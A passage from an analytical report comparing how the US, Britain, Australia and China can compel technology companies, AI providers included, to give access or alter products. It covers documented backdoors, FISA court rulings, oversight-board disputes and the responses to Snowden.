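The Home Office argues that the powers have saved lives and prevented terrorist attacks. In a statement quoted by The Independent's *Home Office loses bid to keep Apple legal challenge private*, it complained of "unilateral moves which prevent investigations into terrorism or serious child abuse". It also told reporters that it did not want blanket access to ADP data and would need authorisation for each account.

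Critics don't accept this reassurance. Big Brother Watch, a British privacy group, said the order opened billions of messages and photos to "mass surveillance and hacking". Proton, which sells encrypted email, told TechRadar that no backdoor can let only the "good guys" in.

The charge of mass surveillance seems too strong if the notice only requires Apple to be able to answer individual warrants. But the act also provides for bulk warrants, and the notice's terms are secret. The warning about hacking is more convincing. To answer a warrant for any ADP account, Apple would need a way into all the accounts the notice covers, and anyone who stole it could get into them too. This danger is real, as Salt Typhoon's intrusion into American wiretap systems shows.

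The government can reasonably reply that Apple already holds the keys for customers who never turned ADP on, so the notice would only return the others to the ordinary level of protection. Many people would accept that level, but the customers who chose ADP presumably wanted more. If Apple had obeyed the notice in secret and kept offering ADP, they would have believed they still had the stronger protection. Apple's withdrawal of ADP weakened its British service but did not deceive customers about the change.

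### Australia's three instruments

Australia passed its Assistance and Access Act in December 2018. The government said encryption affected at least nine in ten priority cases at ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency. The act created three ways to obtain a company's help:

| Instrument | Must the company comply? | What it covers | Who issues it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance request | No | Help the company can already give, or a new ability to help | The head of a police or intelligence agency |
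| Technical assistance notice | Yes | Help the company can already give | The head of ASIO or a police agency |
| Technical capability notice | Yes | A new ability to help | The attorney-general, with the communications minister's approval |

The help can include installing software, modifying a service, substituting one service for another and concealing what was done. The agency still needs a warrant to read messages or do anything else that normally requires one, but no judge has to approve the notice itself. Before the attorney-general issues a capability notice, the company normally has 28 days to respond and can ask a technical expert and a former judge to assess the proposal. A company that refuses to comply can be fined more than A$15 million. Anyone who reveals a notice without permission can go to prison for up to five years, though a company may publish the total number it has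 received.

Officials cannot use any of the three instruments to make a company build a "systemic weakness" into encryption or another form of electronic protection, or to stop it from fixing one. The act defines a systemic weakness as one that affects "a whole class of technology". The definition excludes a weakness introduced selectively into technology connected with a particular person, unless that would probably endanger other people's information.

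The dispute is over what a "class" is. It could mean all smartphones, all iPhones or one version of the iPhone's software. On the widest reading, officials could demand a weakness in every copy of a popular app, because the app would be only part of a larger class. The government says the rule about other people's information would prevent this. Critics reply that a tool made for one suspect's phone may work on any similar phone if it leaks. Apple made the same point about the program the FBI wanted in 2016.

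James Renwick, then the independent monitor of Australia's national security laws, reviewed the act in 2020. He recommended that it define systemic weakness more clearly and that an independent body, rather than the attorney-general and agency heads, approve compulsory notices.

Early official figures suggest that Australian agencies preferred voluntary requests to compulsory notices. Police agencies made seven voluntary requests in 2018–19 and 11 in 2019–20, and issued no compulsory notices. These totals exclude ASIO, whose head said in 2020 that it had used the new powers fewer than 20 times. The low numbers are mildly reassuring, but a company may agree to a request because it knows an order could follow.

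Australia's law is narrower than Britain's in one respect. Its ban on systemic weaknesses covers any new ability to decrypt, and a capability notice cannot require a company to develop the ability to remove encryption. An Australian order like the one Britain reportedly gave Apple would therefore probably be unlawful.

American law is less clear about whether the government can make a company change its product. In the iPhone cases, the FBI had to argue that a general law from 1789 allowed a judge to make Apple write new software. British and Australian ministers can rely on statutes that expressly provide for changes to products, so the dispute is over how far those statutes go. But the FBI had to ask a court for its order, and Apple could oppose it in public.

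### Would these laws reach an AI provider?

The British act covers anyone who offers a telecommunications service to people in Britain. Such services include those for creating, managing or storing communications sent over a network, and a communication can pass "between a person and a thing". A prompt typed into a chatbot fits this wording well. Since 2024 the definition has also covered a company whose system abroad carries another company's service to people in Britain, so it may include the operator of a foreign data centre that hosts a chatbot.

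The Australian act covers anyone who provides an electronic service with at least one user in Australia. It also covers developers of software for use with such a service. A hosted chatbot very probably counts as an electronic service.

As in the United States, an order to record a suspect's conversations under a warrant would be easier to justify than an order to change the model's answers. British capability notices support the collection of information, so they do not obviously allow the government to sabotage somebody's work. But they can support hacking warrants, and an agency might argue that a coding assistant could help carry one out by giving a suspect insecure code that let the agency into his computer. The government could not enforce such a notice in court against a company outside Britain.

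A company in Britain could also receive a national security notice under section 252. With a judicial commissioner's approval, the home secretary can use one to require any steps considered necessary for national security, including helping an intelligence agency. The notice's main purpose must not be something that the agency would need a surveillance warrant to do, but the power is otherwise very broad.

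Australia's ban on systemic weaknesses may protect AI users less than it appears to. It concerns electronic protection such as encryption and passwords, and a provider could make a chatbot give bad advice without affecting either. A company ordered to do this could still object that the order was unreasonable or disproportionate. No such order to an AI company is publicly known in Britain or Australia, so all these interpretations are untested.

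Developers of open-weight models are less exposed because they don't receive users' prompts or control downloaded copies. Someone who only publishes a file probably does not provide a telecommunications service under the British definition. Coverage under Australian law may depend on whether a model's weights count as software.

Both laws formally apply to Chinese and American companies alike if they serve local users, but a company with staff and large customers in London or Sydney has more to lose by refusing. An American AI company may therefore have to answer to allied governments as well as its own, and their orders would be secret too.

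## How do China's legal powers and documented record compare?

Chinese law also obliges companies to help the intelligence agencies, in vaguer terms than the British and Australian acts. Experts disagree about how much the wording requires, but China has no independent court that could block a demand. An American security firm found a backdoor in tax software that a Chinese bank required a foreign customer to install, and Chinese hackers have probably tampered with other companies' products. But no public evidence proves that the Chinese state ordered a vendor to plant a backdoor in a product sold abroad.

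### Two readings of the National Intelligence Law

Critics of Chinese technology usually cite two articles of the National Intelligence Law of June 2017. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law", as translated in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017). It also requires them to protect any intelligence secrets they learn. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to "demand that concerned organs, organizations, or citizens provide needed support, assistance, and cooperation".

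Tanner, who studies Chinese policing and security, reads the 2017 National Intelligence Law as creating a general duty to help on demand. The Counterespionage Law of 2014 mainly required citizens to help stop foreign spies, whereas the 2017 law lets officers demand help with their own spying. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, published by Canada's intelligence service, also finds that citizens have a duty to cooperate. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024) goes further and claims that Article 7 compels Chinese people and companies to steal secrets. That overstates the text, which requires people to assist intelligence work but not to start it themselves.

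Jeremy Daum, who founded the website China Law Translate, argued in 2024 that Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law was not clearly meant to require anyone to gather or share information. He pointed out that the article has no enforcement mechanism, since the law punishes people only for obstructing intelligence work. That work must also be lawful, which might include obeying China's privacy law. Under Article 11, the information the agencies should collect is evidence of foreign-linked conduct that endangers China. Gu Bin, a Beijing law professor, similarly wrote that intelligence work under the law must be "defensive in nature", according to The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China’s National Intelligence Law*.

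Other parts of the law weaken the defensive reading. Under the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), intelligence is also meant to inform major national decisions and protect economic development, and the agencies may work abroad. Daum's point about enforcement is stronger for Article 7 than for Article 14, which expressly lets officers make demands. Anyone who obstructs them faces up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases. Tanner noted that the law does not distinguish obstruction from a mere failure to help, so a company that refused could not be sure of escaping punishment.

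The law's reach outside China is also unclear. Huawei obtained an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun that the law does not cover its foreign subsidiaries or their staff. The Swedish firm Mannheimer Swartling concluded in 2019 that the law covers all Chinese citizens and could cover subsidiaries abroad, though it relied on a literal reading of an English translation. *Kinas underrättelselag* (Carlsson, 2025) adds that several related Chinese security laws can apply outside the country. A Chinese AI developer that moves its headquarters to Singapore may therefore still be subject to these laws, especially if its founders or engineers remain Chinese citizens.

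### What happens if a company says no?

Daum thought a company would find it hard to resist a direct request from the security services. His reading of Article 7 is therefore less reassuring than it seems, because a company can rely on it only if there is somewhere to argue that the law does not require its help.

The law's safeguards require the agencies to respect people's rights and stay within their powers. A company can report abuses to "the relevant authorities", and nobody may retaliate against it for doing so. But Tanner thought companies might have to complain to the agencies themselves, and he found no procedure for suspending a demand or suing over it. He added that rules from 2016 punish lawyers for statements the authorities consider a threat to national security, which may discourage lawyers from fighting a demand.

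In testimony to a US congressional commission on China, Cory (2026) said more broadly that the country has no "independent judiciary capable of reviewing state data access" and no rule that would reveal when access occurs. The commission examines Chinese threats and is not a neutral audience, but his description of the courts is uncontroversial, since they operate under the leadership of the Communist Party.

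Chinese companies sometimes resist parts of the state other than the security services. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that Alibaba and Tencent had refused to give customers' loan data to a credit-scoring company backed by the central bank. Refusing the security services would be far more dangerous, and no Chinese company is publicly known to have done so.

### Duties to help and to hand over data

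Other Chinese laws give companies more specific duties. *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, includes the amendments that took effect in January 2026. Article 30 requires network operators to give the police and state security agencies "technical support and assistance" to protect national security and investigate crimes. "Network operator" includes anyone who provides network services, so it very probably covers a company that hosts a chatbot.

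Network operators must also keep network logs for at least six months and obtain the real identities of people who use messaging and similar services. These rules make it harder for a Chinese company to protect its users by keeping few records, as an American company sometimes can.

Article 30 does not specify whether "technical support" includes changing a product, and the law lists no specific penalty for refusing to provide it. Article 24 forbids companies from installing malicious programs and requires them to fix flaws and tell users about them. Fines for violations can reach 10 million yuan, about $1.5 million, if the consequences are exceptionally serious. A company ordered to plant a backdoor could argue that this would break Article 24, but it would have no independent court to hear the argument.

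*Five Important Takeaways From China’s Draft Data Security Law*, from Stanford University's DigiChina project, quotes a draft article of the 2021 law that required police and national security agencies to follow "strict approval procedures" when seeking data, and companies to cooperate. DigiChina thought this might begin to limit the sweeping National Intelligence Law. The provision became Article 35 of the final law, which does not specify who gives the approval. A company that refuses can be fined between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan, or about $7,000 to $74,000. This is much less than the $250,000 a day that the American government threatened to fine Yahoo, though a Chinese company would probably worry more about losing its licences and about its executives being detained.

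Article 41 of the *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), as published by China Daily, requires telecommunications and internet companies to give investigators "necessary support and assistance" in espionage cases.

### Forty-eight hours to report a flaw

China also collects accidental flaws, under a rule that took effect in September 2021. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, traced how a report can reach China's intelligence services:

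1. A company doing business in China learns of a flaw in its product and must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours, often before it has a patch.
2. The ministry shares the report with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, the national team that responds to computer emergencies.
3. CNCERT/CC gives partner organisations access. One is the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Another is a contractor for the Chinese military.

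Researchers may not publish a flaw before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the company and the ministry. In December 2021, regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because it had not reported a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging program. The 48-hour rule still applies, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

The Ministry of State Security also has its own database, to which 151 Chinese security companies supply at least 1,955 flaws a year. Cary and Del Rosso are almost certain that the ministry assesses these flaws for use in hacking. There is less evidence that the reporting rule has led to attacks. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were exploiting a growing number of previously unknown flaws and called the rule a "likely" cause, but Microsoft had less than a year of data.

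In July 2025 Microsoft restricted the early warnings it gives security firms in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. It had been investigating whether a leak from the warning programme had led to attacks on its SharePoint software, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025).

A reported flaw can give Chinese intelligence time to exploit it before it is patched, even though it is not a backdoor. The NSA had the same advantage with the flaw behind EternalBlue. The main difference is that the NSA found that flaw itself, whereas China requires companies to report the flaws they find. American companies have no general duty to report unpatched flaws to an intelligence agency. But the Chinese rule also covers foreign companies that do business in China, so choosing an American product does not necessarily avoid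 it.

### The powers side by side

The table compares the main orders a company might receive in each country. The entry on new software in the American column concerns the All Writs Act, which the FBI invoked against Apple.

| | US: Section 702 directive | US: All Writs Act order | Britain: technical capability notice | Australia: technical capability notice | China: demand for assistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
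| Who orders it? | Attorney general and director of national intelligence | Federal judge, at prosecutors' request | Home secretary | Attorney-general | State security, police or military intelligence |
| Who approves it? | Surveillance court approves the programme, not each target | The same judge | Judicial commissioner | Communications minister | No independent body; data requests need unspecified approval |
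| Does it cover changes to a product? | Disputed | Disputed; no appeals court has settled it | Yes, including removal of the company's own encryption | Yes, but not a "systemic weakness" | Not stated, but the wording is broad enough |
| Must the company keep it secret? | Yes, though it may publish broad totals | Only if the judge seals the case | Yes, unless the government permits disclosure | Yes, though it may publish totals | Yes, if it involves intelligence secrets |
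| Can the company challenge it? | Yes, in the surveillance courts | Yes, in the ordinary courts | Yes, through an official review and a tribunal | It can ask an expert and a former judge to assess the proposal | It can complain to the authorities; the law sets out no lawsuit |
| Is any company known to have resisted? | An unnamed company, which won in 2022; Yahoo lost in 2008 under an earlier law | Apple, until the FBI dropped the 2016 case | Apple, whose case continues | None publicly known | None publicly known |

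British law expressly lets ministers demand changes to encryption, so on paper it can look more threatening than Chinese law. But the explicit wording also gives companies a text to dispute, and Apple can ask a tribunal whether the act lets the home secretary dictate a product's security features. In China, the agency that makes a demand can largely decide what "assistance" means. The Western safeguards have limits too. Yahoo had a hearing and lost, and no judge has to approve an Australian notice.

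### GoldenSpy and other changes to software in China

The best-documented Chinese backdoor is GoldenSpy. In 2020 the American security firm Trustwave noticed a program on a client's network sending system information to a suspicious Chinese domain. The client had opened an office in China, where its bank required it to install software called Intelligent Tax to pay local taxes. The software worked as advertised but also installed a hidden backdoor.

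CyberScoop reported that the backdoor appeared two hours after the main installation, varied its communications with its control server, and came in two copies. If someone deleted it, it downloaded itself again. SC Magazine reported that it gave whoever controlled it the highest level of access to the computer, and that a second company, Chenkuo Network Technology, had signed the software. This behavior makes it unlikely that the backdoor was a forgotten debugging tool. Trustwave also knew of a "highly similar incident" at a major financial institution and later found a second backdoor, GoldenHelper.

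This is strong evidence of a backdoor, since engineers examined the program itself, but it doesn't show who was responsible. Aisino, which developed Intelligent Tax, belongs to a state-owned defence group, so official involvement is plausible. But Trustwave told SecurityWeek that it did not know "the scope, purpose, or actors behind the threat". Aisino did not respond to questions, according to Insurance Journal's *Cybersecurity Firm Exposes Chinese Tax Software’s Malware That Endangers Networks* (2020). In the case of Dual EC, the NSA certainly supplied the constants, but nobody has shown that it used them to read messages.

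In an earlier case, Nart Villeneuve of the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found in 2008 that TOM-Skype, the Chinese version of Skype, scanned users' chats for sensitive words and uploaded matching messages to servers in China. The servers were so badly secured that he could read the stored messages. Skype said it had known that its Chinese partner filtered chats but not that it stored them. Like the scanner Yahoo reportedly built for the American government, this was a hidden change to a communications service. Villeneuve's evidence is better than the newspaper accounts of Yahoo's scanner, though he did not find an official order for the uploads.

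### The African Union and Huawei

In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that computers at the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa had sent data to servers in Shanghai every night for five years. China had paid for the $200 million building. According to the South China Morning Post, Le Monde also reported hidden microphones in desks and walls. Le Monde's sources were anonymous African Union staff.

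China's envoy called the report of spying on the African Union "preposterous and absurd" (DW, *China calls AU spying report 'preposterous'*, 2018), and the African Union dismissed it too. The organisation had reasons to avoid a quarrel with a major donor, so its denial does not settle the matter. De Tomas Colatin's *African Union headquarters hack (2018)* records that officials inspected the building and replaced its servers. But nobody has released the network logs or the microphones, so this remains an allegation based on anonymous sources, like the report of the NSA's payment to RSA.

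Even if the data did go to Shanghai, that would not prove that a supplier had planted a backdoor, because intruders could have broken in after the computer systems were installed. Suspicion fell on Huawei because it had supplied most of those systems, according to New America's *What’s the Deal with Huawei and This African Union Headquarters Hack?* (2019). A group with suspected Chinese links later stole footage from the building's security cameras, but it is unclear whether the two incidents are connected, according to CCDCOE's *African Union headquarters hack (2020)*.

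Outsiders have examined Huawei's products unusually closely. In 2010, under an arrangement with the British government, Huawei opened a centre in Britain where security-cleared staff could inspect its source code. The centre's oversight board reported serious engineering defects in 2019, but Britain's cybersecurity agency did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. In 2020, American officials told the Wall Street Journal that Huawei could secretly enter mobile networks through interfaces meant for the police. Huawei denied it, and the officials did not publish their evidence.

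### Hackers who altered other companies' products

Hackers linked to China have also tampered with software without the vendor's consent, much as Flame's makers abused Microsoft's signatures. In 2017 intruders put a backdoor into CCleaner, a popular Windows cleanup program, and about 2.3 million machines received it. The attackers then sent a second program to about 40 of those machines at technology and telecommunications companies. Researchers found that the code resembled the earlier work of a Chinese group.

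In 2019 Kaspersky reported a similar attack on the Taiwanese computer maker ASUS. The attackers put a backdoor in the company's update program and signed the program with genuine ASUS certificates. More than 57,000 Kaspersky customers installed the altered program, but the backdoor targeted only about 600 specific computers. Kaspersky linked the attack to a group that Microsoft calls Barium. In 2020 American prosecutors charged five Chinese men associated with the same group, alleging that they had altered software companies' code to reach those companies' customers. None of the five has stood trial.

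In February 2026, the developer of Notepad++, a free text editor, announced that attackers had spent months of 2025 redirecting some users' update requests to servers they controlled. Researchers thought a Chinese state group was probably responsible.

There is good evidence of the tampering in all three cases. It is plausible that Chinese hackers were responsible, but less certain that the state directed them. China routinely denies such charges, and most of the accusations come from Western companies and governments. Avoiding Chinese vendors would not have protected the victims, who were using software from Britain, Taiwan and an international open-source project.

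### Why China's file is thinner

China has had no disclosure on the scale of Snowden's. The nearest equivalent came in February 2024, when someone posted several hundred files from I-Soon, a Shanghai contractor that sold hacking services to Chinese police and intelligence agencies. The files mostly describe breaking into other people's systems. A contractor's files would probably not reveal a secret agreement between the state and a manufacturer.

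The absence of known Chinese cases is therefore weak evidence of restraint. Suppose, for illustration, that a backdoor has a 30% chance of becoming public if the United States planted it and a 5% chance if China did. If each country planted ten, and each backdoor's exposure was independent of the others, the chance that none became public would be about 3% for the United States and 60% for China. This doesn't mean that China has planted undiscovered backdoors, since the record would look much the same if it had planted none.

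Technical inspection depends less on leaks, and Western researchers have strong reasons to search Chinese products. The British examination of Huawei is therefore some evidence, at least about the equipment it covered. But inspectors could miss a well-disguised flaw, and they could not detect an order to hand over data a company already holds, because such an order need not leave a trace in the product.

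## How far do courts, Congress and leaks constrain the American powers?

Defenders of the American system can argue that more of its secrets have come out because it has checks that China lacks. Companies can sue the government and sometimes win. Surveillance laws expire unless Congress renews them. Judges document violations in their opinions, journalists publish secrets, and engineers resign or talk. All of this has happened, but often late or with little effect, and it has mostly benefited Americans.

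Two years after an unnamed company defeated a Section 702 directive, Congress widened the law to cover companies like it. Anthropic won one of its cases against the Pentagon and lost the other. Collection continued after Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but Banner and Backbone reported that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, wants it renewed soon so that internet companies don't refuse to comply. The law's expiry date therefore gives companies some leverage.

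### The surveillance court's ruling of 2011

The court had been approving Section 702 collection since 2008. In May 2011 the government told it for the first time that the NSA's equipment on internet backbones sometimes copied a whole bundle of messages, such as several emails loaded together on a webmail page. If one message in the bundle mentioned a target's email address, the NSA kept them all, including messages between Americans who had nothing to do with the target.

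The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* of October 2011 explains how the NSA estimated the number of bundles it collected that contained domestic messages. Its staff examined a random sample of 50,440 items from the roughly 13.25 million that the equipment had collected in six months. The sample included 5,081 bundles, ten of which contained at least one message whose sender and recipients were all in the United States. The NSA calculated from this that it was collecting between 2,000 and 10,000 such bundles a year.

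The NSA did not make a similar estimate for single messages, saying only that the proportion of domestic ones should be no higher than among the bundles. The judge, John Bates, therefore applied the bundles' rate of about 0.2% to the 11.9 million single messages, which gave roughly 23,000 domestic messages in six months, or up to 46,000 a year. Adding the domestic bundles gives the upper estimate of "as many as 56,000" that The Japan Times (2013) and other newspapers reported.

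Two other figures from the opinion, the yearly total of 250 million communications and PRISM's 91% share, are more doubtful. Savage had warned that they might be inaccurate, and *Don’t cite the Prism v. Upstream collection numbers* (Savage, 2017) later urged other writers to stop using them.

Bates held that the collection of bundles was partly unlawful and partly unconstitutional, because the NSA's rules did too little to protect the Americans whose messages it picked up. He said this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a "substantial misrepresentation" about the scope of a major programme. He also said he could not know how many domestic messages were involved, because there were too many items to review. The court had approved the collection for three years based on a wrong description, and it learned of the mistake only when the government reported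 it.

The ruling led to new restrictions but did not stop the collection. The law gave the government 30 days to fix the problem. The NSA told staff in an internal note, *FAA Certification Renewals With Caveats* (2011), that PRISM was not affected. By 31 October the NSA had new rules that restricted access to the messages most likely to be domestic, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court accepted them a month later.

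The public learned about this in August 2013, 22 months after the court's opinion. According to the International Business Times, the Justice Department had been fighting a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, to keep the opinion secret. The department gave up two months after the first Snowden reports.

### The FBI's searches for Americans

The FBI can search part of the Section 702 data for a particular American's messages without a warrant, but it must have a proper reason. Lawfare's *FISA Court’s Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained* reports that in April 2022 the surveillance court found the FBI had made more than 278,000 searches that broke the rules. Agents had looked for racial justice protesters, activist groups and, according to Locke Step's *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign.

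In an opinion released in May 2023, the court called the violations "persistent and widespread" but approved the FBI's revised rules, EPIC reported. The court also warned that it might limit how many FBI staff had access. A federal judge in Brooklyn later ruled that the FBI's warrantless searches for one US resident's messages were unconstitutional, but let prosecutors keep the evidence.

The FBI has since cut these searches sharply. A 2026 report by the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board put them at about 57,000 in 2023 and 7,400 in 2025, with 98.5% following the rules, according to *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a Volokh Conspiracy blog post that supports renewing the law. Most of the fall came before 2025, since *ODNI Transparency Report Reveals Increased FISA Activity in 2025* (Collins, 2026) notes a slight rise that year. The Justice Department's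 inspector general found a similar compliance rate of 98.6%. But he said he could not conclude that the FBI's problems were "entirely in the past", according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*.

These rates cover only searches the FBI recorded. On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court reportedly objected to a filtering tool that let analysts narrow a broad search to one person's messages. If that person was an American, they were in effect searching for an American without the approval, written reasons and records that the law requires. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* argues that such searches escaped both the audits and the annual count. The oversight board's staff found that the FBI now records each use of the filter as a separate search.

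The court ordered changes to the filters and approved the programme for another year. The law required the government to publish the opinion, or a summary of its legal conclusions, by 13 September. In late October Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff complained that it had published neither. Congress was being asked to renew the programme while the public knew of the latest judicial criticism mainly through press reports.

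### What became of the oversight board

Congress created the five-seat Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board after the commission on the September 11 attacks recommended it. The board published the 2014 account of PRISM.

On 21 January 2025 a White House official emailed two of the board's three Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, asking them to resign within two days, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). They did not, and President Trump dismissed them. He also removed the third Democrat, Sharon Bradford Franklin, whose term was about to end. Just Security's *Fired” Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board* reported that this left one active member, the Republican Beth Williams. It is unclear whether the membership has changed since. The board needs three members for a quorum, which is presumably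 why its staff issued the 2026 report.

LeBlanc and Felten sued. On 21 May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ordered their reinstatement, holding that Congress had clearly meant to protect board members from dismissal at will, MeriTalk reported. In July the D.C. Circuit suspended his order while the government appealed. The court reasoned that a president can dismiss such officials unless a law explicitly prevents it, and that the board's statute does not, according to Bloomberg Law.

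The appeal was then on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a member of the Federal Trade Commission. Scripps News' *Trump removes remaining members of the federal Election Assistance Commission* explains that the final decision, in 2026, widened the president's power to remove officials, with few exceptions. That makes the two men's case harder. Their lawyer told the appeals court in November that Congress had moved the board out of the Executive Office of the President and deleted a key clause from its statute to make the board independent (Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). No ruling from the appeals court was public by early December.

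The 2026 report shows that the staff can still produce useful information. But if the government wins, any member who criticises the intelligence agencies will know that the president can dismiss them for it.

### How long the secrets lasted

The periods in the table run from each secret's start.

| Secret | Start | First credible public warning | Confirmation | Who exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
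| Crypto AG | June 1970, when the CIA and BND bought it | December 1995, in the Baltimore Sun (25 years) | November 2020, by the Swiss parliamentary committee (50 years) | Leakers of the CIA and BND histories |
| Dual EC | 2004, when RSA made it a default | August 2007, from Shumow and Ferguson (3 years) | None from the NSA; newspapers cited the Snowden files in September 2013 (9 years) | Outside researchers, then Snowden |
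| PRISM | September 2007, when Microsoft joined | June 2013, in the Guardian and Washington Post (nearly 6 years) | June 2013, by the director of national intelligence | Snowden |
| Yahoo's scanner | 2015 | October 2016, from Reuters (about 1 year) | None | Former employees |

Some of these dates are debatable. Hans Bühler accused Crypto AG of planting backdoors before the Baltimore Sun did, but the newspaper had documents. Section 702 was public from 2008, so anyone could have known the government had the power behind PRISM, though not which companies it had approached.

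No official body was the first to reveal any of the four secrets. The Swiss committee investigated thoroughly, but only after journalists had obtained the CIA's history of the operation. The surveillance court and the intelligence committees in Congress knew about the collection behind PRISM, but they also worked in secret. Outside researchers found the weakness in Dual EC without a leak, because the standard was public.

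A credible warning did not always end a secret operation. Crypto AG stayed in business for more than 22 years after the Baltimore Sun's story, and Dual EC remained in NIST's standard for more than six years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk. Yahoo's scanner became public fastest, perhaps because the company's own security engineers found it and had not agreed to keep it secret. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern. They also include only secrets that became public, so the typical secret may well last longer.

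### Whom the checks protect

Congress and the courts do oversee compelled access, but they designed that oversight mainly to protect Americans. In the 2011 ruling, for example, Bates noted that the NSA collected at least 1.3 million bundles a year from foreigners abroad who were not targets. He was troubled that if even 1% of those bundles contained an American's message, the NSA would be collecting more than 10,000 additional American communications a year. He made no comparable finding about the foreigners' privacy, because the Fourth Amendment gives little or no protection to foreigners abroad.

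The current debate also focuses on protecting Americans. The proposed warrant would apply to searches for them, and the FBI's compliance rates measure how well it follows rules written for them. The oversight board's staff also found that the NSA follows its rules for choosing targets more than 99% of the time. But those rules allow the NSA to target an engineer in Berlin, so its compliance offers him little reassurance. He may still benefit indirectly when a company challenges a directive or an employee talks to a journalist.

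Covert operations abroad face even fewer checks. The CIA did not need a surveillance-court order to buy Crypto AG, and the makers of Stuxnet used Realtek's signing key without asking the company. Such operations generally come under presidential orders and the agencies' own rules, unless they target Americans. Because no company receives a directive, no company lawyer can object and nothing appears in a transparency report. The surveillance court would oversee a demand for a foreign customer's chatbot conversations, for example, but probably not a secret operation to replace a model file being sent to that customer.

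Congress's intelligence committees are meant to supervise covert operations, and they control the agencies' budgets. But Wyden, who sits on the Senate committee, could not get answers from the NSA about its role in the Juniper affair. Ordinary customers, who lack his access to classified information, have little hope of finding out.

### Does late exposure deter?

Defenders reply that agencies behave better if they expect exposure, even years later. Some evidence supports this. The oversight board's staff inferred from the fall in FBI searches that the new rules were deterring unnecessary ones, and worried that agents had also become reluctant to make proper ones. Former officials told Reuters that the NSA must now weigh the possible fallout before it seeks a backdoor. Cryptographers also learned from the Dual EC affair to distrust unexplained constants, which would make the same trick harder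 to repeat.

Critics answer that few officials or vendors faced penalties over what was revealed. The Cato Institute wrote that the government had not penalized any official for the FBI violations described in the 2022 opinion. The 2011 opinion suggested that the NSA might have broken a criminal law against spying on Americans, but no prosecution is publicly known. No prosecution is publicly known over Dual EC either, and RSA is not known to have faced any official penalty for making it a default. People who disclosed secrets, or whom investigators suspected of doing so, often fared worse, as the cases of Snowden, General Cartwright and Bühler show.

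Both sides have a point, because officials fear exposure more when it is likely to come soon. An FBI agent who makes an improper search leaves a record that an auditor may read within months. The officials who bought Crypto AG in 1970 had little reason to fear newspaper reports that would not appear until 2020.

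## How did other countries respond to the Snowden disclosures?

Many governments condemned American surveillance after June 2013, but most kept buying American technology. China did the most to replace it, and had started before the disclosures. In the European Union, the main practical effect was that courts twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. Since 2025, European governments have tried harder to reduce their dependence on American suppliers, partly because they fear that the US government could cut them off.

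### Protests and cancelled contracts

In July 2013 Germany's interior minister, Hans-Peter Friedrich, advised anyone who feared interception to "use services that don't go through American servers", according to Daily Host News. That October Chancellor Angela Merkel learned that the NSA had apparently monitored her phone, and said that spying among friends was unacceptable. Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, called off a state visit to Washington. Germany and Brazil then sponsored a United Nations resolution on privacy.

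In June 2014 Germany also announced that it would end a contract with Verizon, an American company that ran part of the government's network. The interior ministry cited the links that the NSA affair had revealed between foreign intelligence agencies and companies.

Brazil's best-known decision, to choose Swedish fighter jets over Boeing's in December 2013, is harder to interpret. The deal was worth about $4.5 billion. Business Insider's *New Report Shows Edward Snowden Is Seriously Damaging U.S. Tech Firms* lists it with the Verizon contract as damage from the disclosures, and a Brazilian official told Reuters that the NSA affair had ruined Boeing's chances. Publicly, the government cited price, performance and Saab's willingness to share technology. If the NSA affair was the reason, Brazil was probably punishing Washington rather than protecting its communications.

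Germany's intelligence agency, the BND, kept working with the NSA. In 2015 German newspapers reported that the BND had searched its intercepts for targets the NSA supplied, including European companies and officials.

### How much business did American companies lose?

ITIF, a Washington think tank that promotes technological innovation, estimated in *How Much Will PRISM Cost the U.S. Cloud Computing Industry?* (Castro, 2013) that American cloud companies could lose between $22 billion and $35 billion in revenue by 2016. The lower figure assumes they would lose about 10% of the foreign market, and the higher figure 20%. Castro relied partly on an industry survey in which 10% of respondents outside the United States said they had cancelled a project with an American provider. Forrester's *The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects* estimated that the loss could reach $180 billion,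 but only if customers worried more about spying than they valued the benefits of the cloud.

American providers evidently lost less business than predicted. Forrester concluded in 2015 that the losses were far smaller than people had feared, because more customers had taken charge of their own encryption than had left American providers. ITIF announced the same year that the losses would "likely far exceed" $35 billion, but gave no new figure, according to Fortune (2015). Its claim was not a measurement, since ITIF also said the damage had become impossible to quantify, SecurityWeek reported.

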